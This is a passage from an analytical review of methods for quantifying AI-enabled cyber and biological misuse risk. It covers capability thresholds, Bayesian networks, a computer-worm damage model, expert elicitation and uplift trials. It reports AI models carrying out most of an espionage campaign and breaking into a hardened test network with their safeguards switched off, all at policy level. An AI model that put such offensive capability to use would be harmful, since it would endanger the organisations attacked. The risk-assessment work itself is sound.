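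### The case against capability thresholds

Most of the thresholds that Jackson and colleagues reviewed describe something an AI model can do. OpenAI's "High" level, for instance, includes a model that can automate whole cyberattacks against "reasonably hardened" targets. The Berkeley researchers found five common faults:

- a fixed cut-off between risky and safe models, with no statement of how likely harm is;
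- undefined words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant";
- unclear baselines, which often compare a new model with earlier AI and not with what attackers could do without AI;
- uncertainty about whether a threshold refers to the model alone or to the model in the hands of a novice or an expert;
- too much attention to novel attacks and too little to common ones.

The complaint about baselines is serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company accepts any model that raises the risk by less than 25% over its predecessor. Ten releases that each raise it by 10% over the last would all pass, but together they would multiply the risk by 2.6.

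The objection to fixed cut-offs is weaker, because a rule that restricts any model with more than a 5% chance of enabling a major attack also has a fixed cut-off. A probability would still show how close a model is to the limit. A few companies already use numbers, but these measure effort or damage. Magic, a developer of coding models, refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. A 2023 draft from OpenAI would have rated a model high-risk if it more than doubled an attacker's productivity, but the company later dropped that figure.

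The industry has conceded much of this criticism. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026), the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, lists thresholds from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the same terms that Jackson and colleagues criticise. The association acknowledges that developers have to use their own judgement about what counts as "significant" help. It also defends capability thresholds, arguing that risk thresholds measure the danger more directly but are hard to apply reliably when estimates of future risk are so uncertain. Amazon's threshold is more specific than most because it defines the attacker (someone with undergraduate-level knowledge) and the baseline (other publicly available research or tools), but it leaves "material uplift" undefined.

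Anthropic's 2026 safety policy leaves out cyber risk, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit. Jackson and colleagues note that a separate Anthropic compliance framework does set tiers for cyber risks.

The Berkeley researchers' complaint about novel attacks has held up least well. In January they described a fully automated break-in to a well-protected network as unlikely. In April, Halstead and Righetti report, Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Thresholds for that kind of ability now look well chosen, although they still don't cover the everyday fraud that worried the researchers.

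### From a threshold to a phishing network

To show how a network could help, Jackson and colleagues wrote a sample threshold. An AI model would cross it by changing attackers' methods so much that defenders could not keep up, or by causing a "rapid or dramatic" shift in the threat. They admit that this wording has some of the faults they criticise, and they propose breaking it down into measurable quantities.

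The Berkeley proposal divides attackers' methods into six areas, such as finding software flaws, stealing passwords and manipulating people (social engineering). Within social engineering, it focuses on phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain information or access. The phishing nodes include the AI model's command of language, the credibility of the message, the type of attacker, the rate at which defences detect attacks and the speed at which defenders adapt. The final node represents whether an employee opens a malicious email.

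The researchers collected a good deal of evidence for these nodes, though each piece covers only part of what the network needs.

| Question | Evidence that Jackson and colleagues cite | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing are AI-written messages? | In an experiment, 54% of people clicked, about the same as for human experts' messages and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing | How many such messages get past email filters |
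| How easily can AI build fake websites? | GPT-3.5 took 29 seconds on average for a basic page and succeeded in 31% of attempts | What newer models can do |
| How common is phishing? | 1.13 million attacks in the second quarter of 2025, against 275,000 five years earlier | How many of them used AI |
| How well can AI detect phishing? | Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of messages with no false alarms | How many organisations use such a detector |

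The paper's text does not turn this evidence into probability tables or give a probability for the final node. A rough calculation shows how much would depend on the missing numbers. If a company's filter stops 90% of ordinary phishing emails (an invented figure), the chance that an email gets through and someone clicks is 0.10 × 0.12, or 1.2%. If the filter stops only 80% of AI-written emails, the chance rises to 0.20 × 0.54, or 10.8%. With a detector that catches 97.25% of them, it is 0.0275 × 0.54, or 1.5%. AI could therefore make phishing nine times as effective or barely change it, depending on the filter. This calculation assumes that the emails that get past the filter are no more convincing to people than the rest.

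The number of clicks also doesn't measure financial loss. In 2024 the FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and related deception, with reported losses of just over $70 million, or about $360 per complaint. A network for a threshold set in dollars would need more nodes to model what happens after a click.

The largest gap concerns the AI model itself. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to translate evaluation results into probabilities. A developer may know that its model solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, but the proposal doesn't explain how to infer from that score how credible a phishing email would be. SaferAI filled this gap by asking experts, and anyone building a phishing network would probably have to do the same.

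### Five tests, three of them possible now

Since nobody has data on intolerable AI harms, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking a network with a scheme that Pitchforth and Mengersen published in 2013 for networks built from expert opinion. The scheme has seven tests, modelled on how psychologists validate their measuring instruments. Jackson and colleagues adapt five of them to AI cyber risk.

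| Test | Question | Could anyone run it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological validity | Does the structure match established accounts of how cyberattacks unfold? | Yes, using the diagram alone |
| Face validity | Do specialists think the network measures what it should? | Yes, using the diagram alone |
| Content validity | Does it include everything that matters for the threshold? | Yes, but reviewers can only notice omissions they think of |
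| Concurrent validity | Do its results agree with other measures, such as simulated attacks? | Only once the tables are complete, and only with results that did not go into them |
| Predictive validity | Does it anticipate new incidents? | For ordinary phishing, once the tables are complete; for catastrophes, no |

The tests that need only a diagram cannot show whether the probabilities are right. Two networks with the same arrows would get the same scores even if the probability of a successful attack were 1% in one and 50% in the other.

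For the predictive test, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a network would have predicted two real campaigns. Early in 2025, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI did 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign by itself. Two incidents are too few for this test, for the same reason that two groundings were too few for the Croatian ship network.

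Phishing offers a much better test because it is common. Many companies send their employees fake phishing emails as a drill. Researchers could use a network to forecast the click rates at 50 companies next quarter, then compare the forecasts with the results, including those from companies where almost nobody clicked. Accurate forecasts would be real evidence that the phishing part of the network is accurate, but they wouldn't test the rest.

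### GovAI's model of computer worms

Halstead and Righetti took a simpler approach to a different attack, a worm, which is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself. They did provide numbers. In 2017 the worms WannaCry and NotPetya damaged data on computers around the world, causing losses that Halstead and Righetti estimate at about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. Both worms relied on attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked. Halstead and Righetti call such code an "elite exploit", meaning that it spreads without any action by the victim, gives the attacker a high degree of control and works against software on more than 10 million systems. They conclude that developing one is the main obstacle for most would-be attackers.

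They then asked how the risk would change if a study found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. This question connects a specific evaluation result to an economic loss, a step the phishing network lacks.

Their model, like SaferAI's, sorts attackers into five classes on RAND's scale. For each class, the yearly probability p of a major attack is the probability that its members are able to launch one, multiplied by the probability that at least one of them would be willing. The expected damage from the first major attack is then

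expected damage = (1 − ∏(1 − p)) × damage per attack.

The part in brackets is the probability that at least one class attacks. With three classes and invented probabilities of 2%, 5% and 10%, it comes to 16%. At $10 billion per attack, the expected damage is $1.6 billion a year. If AI raises the first class's probability from 2% to 20%, the probability of at least one attack rises to 32% and the expected damage nearly doubles, to $3.2 billion.

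The inputs came from Halstead and Righetti and from a survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered the first round, but only four of the experts answered the second. Halstead and Righetti set the damage per attack themselves, at $1 billion to $150 billion, and used Monte Carlo sampling to calculate the results. They estimate that the new AI capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage.

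They also asked respondents to estimate the overall risk directly, which allowed a comparison that SaferAI had wanted to make but lacked the resources for. The table gives the median answers for 2026.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, without further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, with the new AI capability | 41% | 15% |
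| Expected damage from all such worms, without further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with the new AI capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Both groups expected the capability to multiply the risk by about three to five, but the absolute figures are much less consistent. Halstead and Righetti find the $15 billion and $10 billion figures implausible, because damage from major worms since 2009 has averaged only about $1 billion a year. They put more weight on their other estimates.

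The model leaves out many factors, most of them deliberately. It does not include the probability that AI will gain the capability, so it cannot give the risk from any particular AI model. The median expert expected AI to gain the capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. They answered before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative. The model also assumes that AI does not help defenders, stops at the first major attack, and excludes espionage, physical damage and political consequences.

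An attacker whose worm can change its own code after release might not need to clear the obstacle of finding a single elite exploit, and GovAI's whole estimate depends on that obstacle. Guan (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, warns of worms that can work out new attacks for each target as they spread. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* reports that the researchers built their prototype in an isolated virtual environment, so it shows that such worms are possible but not how often criminals would release them.

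Halstead and Righetti defend simple models by arguing that each extra factor gives the modeller another choice that others will struggle to check. Jackson and colleagues envisage a large set of variables in the long run, though they expect the first networks to be small or medium-sized. A simple model can also leave out something useful. The worm model, for example, has no separate factor for the number of attackers in each class, and Halstead and Righetti say they would probably add one if they built it again.

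### Three claims about Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues make three claims for Bayesian networks that the worm model helps to test. One is that networks can "handle data scarcity while still producing meaningful results". The fish, ship and chemical-plant studies supported this claim for mapping how harm could occur, but not for estimating probabilities to compare with a threshold. Jackson and colleagues warn that there may be too little data to estimate such probabilities, and they chose cyber risk partly because a network needs a strong evidence base.

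Halstead and Righetti's worm model is evidence against the Berkeley proposal's claim that Monte Carlo simulation typically requires historical datasets. They ran their simulation on survey answers about a type of attack with two major precedents. The median results typically differed by less than 20% between the two families of probability distribution they tried.

Jackson and colleagues also say that representing each node as a probability distribution prevents false precision. But a 30% chance that an AI-written message is of expert quality is still a single number. As with the failure rates of the two safety valves, readers can't tell how much evidence supports it.

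Adding ranges helps, but the ranges can be too narrow. Halstead and Righetti used experts' answers about a $10 billion worm to calculate an expected damage of $2.4 billion a year, with a 90% range of $0.5 billion to $12 billion. When the same experts estimated the damage from all worms, their median answer was $15 billion, above the top of that range. The superforecasters' answers showed the same pattern. The second question also covers smaller worms and repeated attacks, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to cause most of the harm. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from how they asked the questions, and the range did not include that uncertainty.

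### Upkeep, biased sources and intolerable risk

The Berkeley researchers acknowledge that after a network's launch, someone would have to supply new evidence regularly and review the structure as well as the numbers. The two campaigns of 2025 show why the structure would need review. A network built around criminals who direct an AI step by step would have needed different nodes within months, once the AI was doing most of the work itself. Some of the phishing evidence was already old when the paper appeared. GPT-3.5 failed to build many of the fake websites partly because it could process only about 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once, while GPT-5 can process 400,000.

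Jackson and colleagues also warn that the industry may exaggerate threats such as phishing in its reports to increase demand for security products. They propose combining many different sources. This works if the sources err in different directions, but a network that combined ten security companies' reports could repeat an exaggeration they all share. One source for the phishing case is a survey by Proofpoint, which sells email security.

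Even an accurate network could not determine which risks are intolerable. Jackson and colleagues call this a societal question and point out that people exposed to AI-enabled attacks have not chosen the risk and have little influence over those who create it. Existing limits differ widely, according to figures from Halstead and Righetti. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. Another attack like NotPetya, which caused $10 billion in harm, would count as a catastrophe under SB 53's threshold but not under OpenAI's.

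### What the EU code and SB 53 require

Neither the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor SB 53 requires a developer to calculate a numerical probability. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies that sign the code agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may give these as a percentage range and an amount of damage in euros, or in words such as "unlikely" and "high".

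The field has not settled which methods count as the "state of the art" called for in the code. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and only limited use of established risk methods for frontier AI. A company could therefore defend using either a Bayesian network or a table of verbal ratings.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't specify how likely the harm must be, and "material" is one of the words that Jackson and colleagues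 object to in company frameworks.

SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and allows them to be descriptions of capabilities. The Berkeley proposal overstates the law by describing it as requiring developers to set measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards. A developer could comply with both the code and SB 53 without producing the number that a Bayesian network would supply.

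## Priors and sparse data in the earlier fields and in frontier AI

A developer calculating a probability of harm would have to fill in every probability table in its network, starting with the priors. Network builders in the earlier fields had to do the same, and many also relied on experts. The fields differ mainly in how soon events could show that a number was wrong.

| Field | Main source of the numbers | When outcomes could expose a wrong number |
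|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | Patient records or an expert | Soon, because hospitals often learn the true diagnosis |
| Aviation | About 35,000 accident and incident reports, plus experts | Within years for accident rates, much later for influences such as fatigue |
| River fish | 949 survey cases, plus experts | Within one to five years |
| Groundings of small passenger ships | Experts, some statistics and figures from larger ships | After many seasons |
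| The largest bank losses | Loss records and experts' scenarios | After about 3,000 bank-years |
| AI-assisted ransomware | Nine experts | Perhaps never, because public statistics don't separate these attacks |
| AI-assisted biological attacks | Experts | Only after an attack, though years without one set an upper limit |

In the lower rows, a wrong number can stay in the network for as long as anyone uses the network. The answer then depends largely on the choice of prior and the weight an analyst gives each expert.

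### Two analysts and one flag

The three-node example in the first section used a prior of 0.10 that an AI model helps novices with cyberattacks, and an evaluation then flagged the model. Suppose one analyst starts from 0.01 and another from 0.30, and they agree on everything else. A flag is four times as probable if the model helps novices than if it does not, so both analysts multiply their odds by four. Odds of 1 to 99 become 4 to 99, and odds of 3 to 7 become 12 to 7.

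| Prior that the model helps novices | After the flag | Attack estimate before the flag | Attack estimate after the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 2.2% | 3.5% |

The more worried analyst's odds were about 42 times the other's before the flag (3/7 divided by 1/99), and they still are afterwards. Evidence can't shrink this ratio as long as both analysts accept the same likelihood ratio. The gap between their probabilities has grown from 29 percentage points to 59.

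Suppose a regulator restricts any model with more than a 2% chance of leading to an attack. With or without the flag, the analyst who started at 0.01 would leave this model alone and the one who started at 0.30 would restrict it. The evaluation changes the decision only for an analyst who started in between.

More evidence would eventually bring the two close enough for practical purposes. After five independent flags, their probabilities would be 0.91 and 0.998, and their attack estimates would be 4.6% and 5.0%. But running the same evaluation five times doesn't produce five independent flags, because any flaw in it would affect every run. A doctor can also take a prior from records of how common a disease is, but nobody has comparable records of which AI models turned out to help novices.

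### How much an expert's estimate should count

Experts can also agree on an estimate but differ in how confident they are in it. Rohmer (2020), in *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks*, reviews the standard way to represent this confidence, the equivalent sample size that Heckerman described. Suppose two experts both think novices with AI would succeed at one step of an attack 10% of the time. The analyst treats one expert's estimate as equivalent to 10 observations and the other's as equivalent to 100. Testers then run 20 trials, and the novices succeed in 8.

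Weight of 10: (1 + 8) / (10 + 20) = 30%

Weight of 100: (10 + 8) / (100 + 20) = 15%

The estimates and the data are the same, but one answer is twice the other. If novices kept succeeding 40% of the time, it would take 200 trials to raise the lower figure to 30%.

An analyst can choose the weight by asking the experts how sure they are. Under the usual statistical model, a weight of 10 corresponds to being 95% sure that the true rate lies between 0.3% and 34%, and a weight of 100 narrows that range to about 5% to 17%. The analyst can therefore convert any range an expert gives into a number of observations. However, this method gives the most influence to whoever sounds most certain, and the SaferAI study found only a loose link between the width of its experts' ranges and how far those experts were from the group.

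The analyst should therefore treat stated confidence as a starting point and check it. If the weight of 100 were justified, 8 or more successes in 20 trials would happen only about once in 650 repetitions of the experiment, compared with about once in 34 for a weight of 10. The trials are therefore a good reason to trust the confident expert less. The team that modelled the Goulburn River, by contrast, sometimes gave experts more weight when the data produced tables that looked unrealistic. Either adjustment is easier to defend if the analyst sets the rule before seeing the data. The expert's record on earlier questions whose answers are now known is a better basis for the weight.

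### When the quantity itself changes

More data can settle a disagreement between experts about a fixed rate, but if the rate is changing, old data can mislead all of them. Suppose an AI model completes an attack step in 2 of 50 attempts one year, and its successor completes it in 8 of 20 the next. Pooling the results gives 10 of 70, or 14%, about a third of the successor's observed rate of 40%. An analyst could count each old attempt as a fifth of a new one, which gives 28%, but would have to guess how much to discount the old attempts.

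The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has had to revise such an estimate repeatedly. It measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete, using the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. The revision makes a large difference to a forecast:

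| Doubling time | Growth in task length after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times |

AISI had tested how fragile the newer figure was by leaving out one AI model at a time, which kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate from three months before falls outside that range, and the test did not predict how the next two models would perform. Such a test can show whether a past trend depends on one observation, but not whether the trend will continue. The doubling time also depends on the starting date. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research calculated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024.

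AISI's expectations proved wrong again in December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

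Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about this test. If the true success rate were below 78%, the chance of such a run would be less than 5%. The implications for real companies are much less certain. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. On the other hand, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers the result a minimum estimate of what the models can do. An analyst could now set one capability node close to certainty and still know little about how often real attacks would succeed.

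After the result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget. SaferAI published its cyberattack models in December 2025, so by that standard they were outdated within a year. An analyst can partly update the models by entering a higher benchmark score, without changing the probability tables. But the tables also go out of date as criminals get better at using AI and firms improve their defences.

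### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Evidence on biological risk arrives much more slowly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models and the internet, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

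Nine successes in total are too few to settle much. This result is about 2.6 times as probable if AI has no effect as it is if AI doubles the success rate, according to a simple calculation that fits the underlying rate separately under each hypothesis. Someone who had thought a doubling three times as likely as no effect would still think it slightly more likely after seeing the result.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A network for biological risk could use this result to estimate uplift. If novices without AI completed some step 10% of the time (an invented figure), the estimate with AI would be 14%, with an interval from 7% to 26%. Fitting a bell curve to the interval on a logarithmic scale gives roughly a one in eight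 chance that AI more than doubles success. A table with only the 1.42 would leave out that possibility and the researchers' 14.5% probability that AI doesn't help at all.

The trial also provides a rare test of experts' forecasts about uplift. Subject specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. These forecasts were almost twice the actual rate for the internet group and five times the actual rate for the AI group. A developer could have used them as priors and updated them with the trial's results.

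| Weight of each forecast | Internet group | AI group | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 observations | 7.2% | 7.7% | 1.1 times |
| 100 observations | 9.7% | 17.5% | 1.8 times |

Even after the largest public trial of its kind, whether AI appeared to matter would depend largely on the weight given to the forecasts. The forecasters overestimated how well novices would do in a laboratory, but scaling down all expert estimates in response would not be safe, because AISI underestimated how well AI models would do in its simulated network.

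The trial's results are also becoming dated, and Hong and colleagues warn against using them as a worst-case estimate for frontier AI. The AI models of mid-2025 often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and newer models may make fewer of these errors. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because people learn manual techniques more easily by watching them done.

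### Why rough numbers may be good enough for diagnosis but not for AI

Medical networks kept working well when researchers added random errors to their probabilities, which might suggest that AI risk models can also work with rough numbers. Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues, in *Issues in the Probability Elicitation Process of Expert-Based Bayesian Networks*, mention another encouraging case, a network on oesophageal cancer that used more than 4,000 probabilities supplied by doctors and predicted the correct stage of the disease for 85% of patients.

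These tests measure whether a network favours the right diagnosis, which is easier than getting a small probability right. Suppose a network gives disease A a probability of 90%, B 8% and C 2%, and an error then triples the odds of C. A falls only to 87%, so the diagnosis is the same, but C rises to almost 6%. If a doctor had to act on any chance of C above 3%, the error would change the decision. Like the doctor's rule, a risk threshold for AI depends on the size of a small probability, whatever the most likely outcome is. AI developers also usually have weaker evidence than pathologists, often just a few benchmark scores that may share the same flaws.

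Even a medical network can be fragile in places. Rohmer describes a small one for cancer, in which a patient has a raised calcium level but is not in a coma. The probability that this patient has a brain tumour depends on x, the chance that someone with raised calcium and no tumour falls into a coma:

P(tumour) = 0.03 / (1.03 − x)

The network's value for x is 0.80, which gives 13%. If the correct value were 0.95, the answer would be 38%.

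The medical results are a better guide when a developer only needs a ranking, such as which of two safeguards to install first, or when the evidence is as one-sided as in Zero Energy. They are little help in judging whether the chance of a catastrophe is above or below 1%.

### Ranges and sensitivity analysis

When the exact probabilities are unknown, one option is a credal network, which gives each probability a range. It represents every ordinary network with the same arrows and with probabilities within those ranges. Software then finds the lowest and highest answers that any of these networks would give. The table shows the results of this method, and of sensitivity analysis of one input at a time, for the estimated 2.2% chance of an attack after a flag. All the ranges are invented.

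| Input | Range | Attack estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prior that the model helps novices | 0.01 to 0.30 | 1.2% to 3.5% |
| The evaluation's accuracy | From 70% detection with 30% false alarms to 90% with 10% | 1.8% to 3.0% |
| Probability of an attack if the model helps | 0.03 to 0.08 | 1.6% to 3.2% |
| Probability of an attack if it does not help | 0.005 to 0.02 | 1.9% to 2.9% |
| All of these together | As above | 0.6% to 6.8% |

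The last row gives the credal network's result, a range that reflects the uncertainty better than the single figure of 2.2%. A regulator with a 2% limit can't decide from this range alone. A range can support a decision if all of it lies on one side of the limit, or if the regulator has a rule for ranges that cross it, such as restricting a model until its developer can show that the upper end is acceptable.

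Credal networks also have practical drawbacks. They require special software, and the calculations can become very slow in large networks. Rohmer lists only 20 applications of credal networks and a related method, although they include landslides, maritime accidents and a nuclear plant. He also repeats a warning that such methods may bring "more confusion than insights" to decision makers. The ranges usually come from experts, who may make them too narrow. But an analyst who allows a prior anywhere from 0 to 1 will learn nothing, because the range will still run from 0 to 1 after any number of flags.

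The other rows show the weakness of changing one input at a time. No single input moves the estimate outside 1.2% to 3.5%, but changing them together moves it much further. Analysts can vary two inputs at once fairly easily, but Rohmer notes that the standard method soon becomes unmanageable with more. Some researchers instead vary all the inputs together by random sampling and calculate how much each contributes to the spread of the estimates.

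Sensitivity analysis is still useful because it shows where better evidence would help. With the original prior of 0.10, a perfect detection rate would raise the probability that a flagged model helps novices only from 0.31 to 0.36. Cutting false alarms from 20% to 5% would raise it to 0.64. A developer who wants more informative flags should therefore run the evaluation on models known to be harmless, which is much easier than finding more harmful ones.

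### Better experts and better data

Training experts to judge their own uncertainty should help, though it is hardest for the very small probabilities that AI thresholds need. Nunes and colleagues describe how people stay too close to the first figure they hear and tend to mark the middle of a scale. One common remedy is to ask about frequencies, such as how many patients in 100 would have a symptom, but few people can picture 100 occurrences of a rare event. Rohmer reports a similar criticism of the wheel of fortune that Heckerman described, which is that it works poorly for very small probabilities. A good forecasting record does not guarantee accuracy either, since superforecasters contributed to the mistaken predictions for the biology trial.

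Experts can often say that one probability is higher than another even when they can't put a number on either, so they may do better if the analyst asks only for the ordering. In tests that Rohmer describes, adding these orderings to scarce data improved the estimates more than adding experts' numerical guesses did, and it still helped when some of the orderings were wrong. A rule of this kind, that a more capable AI model never gives an attacker less help, would have prevented the dips in SaferAI's language-model estimates.

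More trials would help most, but they would have to be large. If only 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, more than four times as many as in the 2025 trial. A smaller trial can yield more if researchers record how far each person gets. Hong and colleagues did this and found that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, even though it did no better at finishing the core tasks. A network that breaks an attack into steps could use these results directly. Researchers would need to repeat the trial as AI models improve, and each one would take months to run and analyse.

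## Structural assumptions in the earlier fields and in frontier AI

Even if trials gave accurate probabilities for every step of an attack, an analyst would still have to decide how the steps fit together. That decision determines part of the network's structure, and a mistake in it can distort an estimate as badly as a poor prior can. More data on the separate steps won't correct that mistake.

### Where the structures came from

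In the earlier fields, builders could often draw on more than their own judgement. The Dutch aviation team converted event sequences and fault trees into a network. In the chemical-plant network, the distances between tanks and the heat of a fire determine which tank can ignite which. The Pathfinder team relied on one pathologist for its arrows, but it could compare versions with and without them on real cases. Builders still made mistakes. For example, the SERENE network for safety arguments could not distinguish frequent mild failures from frequent catastrophic ones, and better data on frequency or severity alone would not have revealed the fault.

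AI researchers have less to guide them than researchers in the earlier fields had. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk, and they warn that these choices are hard to revisit later. If two teams model the same risk with different kinds of diagram, their results are hard to compare.

Before choosing the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, SaferAI's researchers considered attack trees, which lay out the possible routes through a particular computer system. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, they rejected these because no single system is typical, data on specific systems are sparse, and experts would have had to estimate too many probabilities. Murray and colleagues also say they avoided steps that would send attackers down different paths, and steps that help an attacker but aren't essential. This leaves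 a chain of necessary steps, which experts can estimate more easily. However, the chain can account for an attacker who fails one way and tries another only within the estimate for a single step.

### A five-step attack

Suppose an attack has five steps and attackers succeed at each step half the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵).

Now suppose that half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, while the other half succeed with probability 0.1. Each step still succeeds half the time overall, so statistics on single steps would look exactly the same. But the probability that an attack succeeds is now

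0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.295, or 29.5%.

Assuming independence makes the estimate more than nine times too low. It can also distort the estimated effect of AI. Suppose AI raises the unskilled attackers' success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 at every step and doesn't help the skilled ones. The average success rate at each step rises from 0.5 to 0.7. An analyst who treats the steps as independent will report that the probability of a successful attack has risen more than fivefold, from 3.1% to 16.8%. The correct probability rises only from 29.5% to 31.1%, because even with AI an unskilled attacker has only a 3% chance of completing all five steps.

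Assuming independence can also overstate an attacker's chance of success. If an attacker needs only one of two methods to work, and each works half the time, the formula for independent events, which SaferAI uses in such cases, gives a 75% chance of success. With the original mix of skilled and unskilled attackers, the chance is 59%, because the unskilled tend to fail at both. An analyst therefore can't correct for a missing common cause by raising every estimate.

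### Testing SaferAI's chain of steps

SaferAI's method does take some account of dependence between steps. It begins with a rule that is true of any set of events:

P(all steps succeed) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × ...

To make the questions easier, the researchers asked experts to estimate the probability of each step given only the previous step and the AI model's benchmark score. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* treats this as equivalent to conditioning on all earlier steps when calculating overall success, on the grounds that an attack fails if any step fails.

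That reason is not sufficient, as the five-step example shows. Among attackers who pass the first step, 90% are skilled, so the probability that they pass the second is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Read literally, the shortcut uses 0.82 for each of the last four steps:

0.5 × 0.82⁴ = 0.226, or 22.6%.

The full rule uses probabilities that rise along the chain, because each success makes it more likely that the attacker is skilled:

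0.5 × 0.82 × 0.890 × 0.899 × 0.900 = 0.295, or 29.5%.

Whether the shortcut works therefore depends on how the experts interpret the question. If an attack stops at its first failure, anyone who has completed step 4 must also have completed steps 1 to 3. Experts who picture this kind of attack will give the probabilities in the full rule, and the answer will be exact. Many experts probably interpret the question this way. But the researchers say that the steps in the formula need not follow the order of the attack, and that attackers may repeat a step. Success at the previous step on the list then doesn't guarantee success at the steps before it. Asking experts to assume that every earlier step on the list has succeeded would remove the ambiguity with almost no extra effort.

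The size of the error depends on how much the attackers differ. In every row of this table, each step succeeds half the time overall.

| Success rate per step for the two groups of attackers | Independent steps | Literal reading of the shortcut | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 3.1% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 3.1% | 10.7% | 16.4% |
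| 0.9 and 0.1 | 3.1% | 22.6% | 29.5% |

Each of SaferAI's scenarios covers a narrow range of attackers and targets, which probably rules out differences as large as those in the last row. In the second and third rows, the literal reading gives an answer between a sixth and a third too low, a modest error compared with the disagreements over the number of attackers.

If an analyst doesn't know how capable an AI model is, the probabilities of all the attack steps it helps with should rise and fall together. The network represents this dependence because the benchmark node is their common parent. Once the analyst enters a score, however, that score applies to every attack, and the network still leaves out differences among attackers and among targets. For example, a firm with careless staff and old software is easier to attack at every step, whatever the AI model's score.

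SaferAI's simulation also takes all the values in each sample from the same expert. If one expert gave a probability of 0.9 for each of five steps and another gave 0.1, the average probability of completing all five would be 29.5%. Choosing an expert at random for each step would give 3.1%. The higher figure is the same as if half the attackers had a 0.9 chance at each step and the other half had a 0.1 chance, although neither expert believes that the attackers are such a mixture.

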